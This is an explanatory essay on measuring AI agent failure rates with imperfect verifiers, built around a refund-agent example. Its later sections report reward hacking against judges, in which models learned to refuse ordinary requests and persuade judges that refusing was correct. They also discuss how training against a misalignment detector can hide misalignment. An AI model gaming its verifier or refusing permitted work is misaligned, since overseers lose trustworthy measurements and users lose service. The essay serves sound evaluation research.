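The table assumes that the shop knows the detection rate. If the verifier caught 10 of 20 known failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 27%, and the bound would rise from 0.2% to about 0.37%. The table also assumes that the runs are independent and typical of real use. A hundred runs on each of thirty test cases provide much less evidence than one run with each of 3,000 different customers.

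The last row matters most, because a detection rate is an average over different kinds of failure. A verifier could catch every invented price but miss every large refund split across two cases. For split refunds, d would then be zero and the probability of no flags would be 1, however often the agent made them. Having the same verifier rate three million runs instead of 3,000 would not change this, but the shop could find the split refunds by adding up each customer's payments.

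Rare, severe failures are hard to assess even with a good verifier. If the agent sends a customer 34,000 dollars instead of 340 in one case out of 100,000, there is only about a 3% chance that 3,000 runs include an example. Even with perfect detection, the shop would need about 300,000 clean runs to bound the rate at one in 100,000. It would also have few real examples for testing how often the verifier catches the mistake, so it would have to plant some, and those may be easier to spot.

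### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that d and a are the same for the new runs as for the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate remains unbiased if only the failure rate changes, so the shop can measure its verifier on equal numbers of good and bad runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares scientific reviews written by people and models, relies heavily on the assumption. It applies error rates from 164 labelled pairs of comments to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption as a limitation.

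An update to the agent can make the correction inaccurate. Suppose the new version makes fewer obvious mistakes and more that are hard to spot. It still fails in 8% of runs, but the verifier now detects only 20% of the failures. The verifier flags about 3.4% of runs, and correcting that figure with the old detection rate of 50% gives a failure rate of 3%. The shop would conclude that the update had removed most of the failures, when it had mainly made them harder to detect. Tests of verifiers on web tasks have similarly found more false passes for runs by stronger agents.

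*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the correction made the result worse. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, could tell Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones moderately well, marking the right ones correct 38 percentage points more often than the wrong ones. For Gemma the difference was only 9 points.

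| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Random sample of labels, adjusted by the ratings | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign. A small gap between d and a makes this worse because the formula divides by that gap, which magnifies any error in it. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. The last method got the sign right but overestimated the difference.

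That last method is called prediction-powered inference. For the shop, it would start with runs by the current agent that staff had chosen at random and read, and use the verifier only to adjust the result:

f = failure rate in the sample + λ (share flagged in all runs − share flagged in the sample)

If staff find failures in 8% of 200 runs, and the verifier flags 7% of those runs but 6% of a much larger set, the 200 runs were probably slightly worse than average. With λ = 0.65, the estimate falls from 8% to about 7.4%. The method sets λ according to how informative the verifier is, so with a useless verifier λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the staff's own figure. However, the shop needs new labels whenever the agent changes.

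Fiedler recommends checking whether the error rates differ between the models before using the same rates to correct for both, but warns that passing this check is not enough. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check found no clear difference in error rates, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

New tasks can also change the false alarm rate. If the shop starts selling travel and the verifier rates ordinary cancellations as suspicious, the estimated failure rate will rise even if the agent handles every case properly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reduces this problem by setting a separate threshold for each judge in each test environment, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. The shop could do the same for refunds and travel, but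 it would need labelled runs of both.

### Searching for unlikely runs

All of these estimates depend on the runs that the agent happened to produce. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that asks a manager for approval today might pay without it in the same case tomorrow. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents BOA, a system that searches for unlikely runs instead of waiting for them to occur.

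The user specifies the model, its sampling settings, the task, the tools and a judge. The user also chooses a likelihood budget ε, which excludes very improbable runs. A run of n tokens is within the budget if its probability is at least ε times the average probability of the first n tokens of a run by that agent. The safety score is the share of probability within the budget that belongs to safe runs:

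safety score = Σ P(safe runs within the budget) / Σ P(all runs within the budget)

In the refund example, suppose the agent has a 60% chance of asking a manager, a 35% chance of refusing the claim and a 4% chance of paying without approval. The remaining 1% covers runs outside the budget, which the safety score excludes, so the score is 95/99, or about 96%. A single test would probably show a safe run and miss the unapproved payment.

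Real agents have too many possible runs to list, so BOA builds a tree. It extends the agent's text four tokens at a time in up to ten directions, has the judge score the branches and carries out the agent's tool calls. It explores widely at first, then concentrates on branches that look unsafe.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on 72 tasks from an existing safety benchmark. On some tasks, all four models had behaved safely when they always chose the most likely next token. The search still found unsafe runs on those tasks, where the best-scoring model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average safety score of 0.88. The search took an average of two to six minutes per task, depending on the model.

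The score of 0.88 is harder to interpret as a probability because the paper describes it in two ways. In the definition, each run is weighted by its likelihood, but in the description of the experiments, the score is the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. Because the search concentrates on unsafe branches, an unweighted fraction would make an agent look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

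The framework also depends on a reliable judge. Lin and colleagues used the benchmark's own model judge and removed tasks where it could not reliably label the models' usual output. But the judge may do worse on the unusual output that the search looks for, and the paper reports no human check of the unsafe runs that the search found. If the judge never recognises a missing approval, the refund agent scores 1 even if the search reaches every run within the budget.

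### Training an agent against its verifier

A developer could use the verifier's ratings as a reward to train the agent, as well as to measure it. The agent's behaviour would then change in response to the verifier, so any error rates measured for the verifier on earlier runs may no longer apply.

In the forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott explains the difference with an example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 90% of them produce a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned AI is enough to make it pass.

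If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test during training, the easiest change is often one that only hides the problem. The final AI passes, but its chance of being aligned is probably still about 10%. If the developer instead tests each AI after training, discards any that fail and tries another idea, the chance rises to 50%, because out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass. The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% for an AI trained with the penalty is a judgment about how training is likely to go.

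Training the refund agent on the verifier's ratings could reward it for obtaining approvals, or for writing closing messages that make the verifier stop checking for approvals. Using the ratings only to choose among agents that are already trained does not train any of them to write such messages, though it can still select an agent that the verifier misjudges.

MacDermott concedes that the benefit of testing afterwards may be small. If only 1% of AIs are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that an AI is aligned to only about 2%. A commenter adds that the ideas may not be independent, so if one fails, most of the others may fail too. In practice, developers also use the results of one test to decide what to try next, which gradually turns testing into a form of training. MacDermott accepts this but thinks the effect is much weaker than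 training on the test directly.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the sharp division. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of good behaviour, so a developer has to choose which to train on and which to hold back for testing. This seems right and is compatible with MacDermott's main point. The shop can train on some of its checks as long as it keeps others out of training and does not treat a high score on the checks it trained on as independent evidence.

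In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then used the small judges' scores to train chat models. When the judges gave a score immediately, the chat models eventually earned almost perfect scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from the stronger judge fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. The judges had agreed closely with the stronger judge on a fixed set of answers, so their accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how reliable their scores would be during training.

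Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the chat models they trained also earned high scores from the stronger judge. When the researchers read one of these models' answers, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and persuade judges that refusing was correct. This also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how to predict which flaws in a judge a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

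These were single answers from chat models, not runs by agents with tools, but the result limits what a second verifier can establish. If the shop trains its refund agent on one verifier and tests it with another, the two may share a weakness that the agent has learned to exploit. Suppose the second verifier then flags 2% of the agent's failures and 2% of its good runs. If the shop still uses the 50% detection rate from before training, the corrected failure rate is (2 − 2) / (50 − 2) = 0%, whatever the true rate is. To find the failures, the shop would need staff to read a random sample of cases or compare the payments with the managers' approval log.
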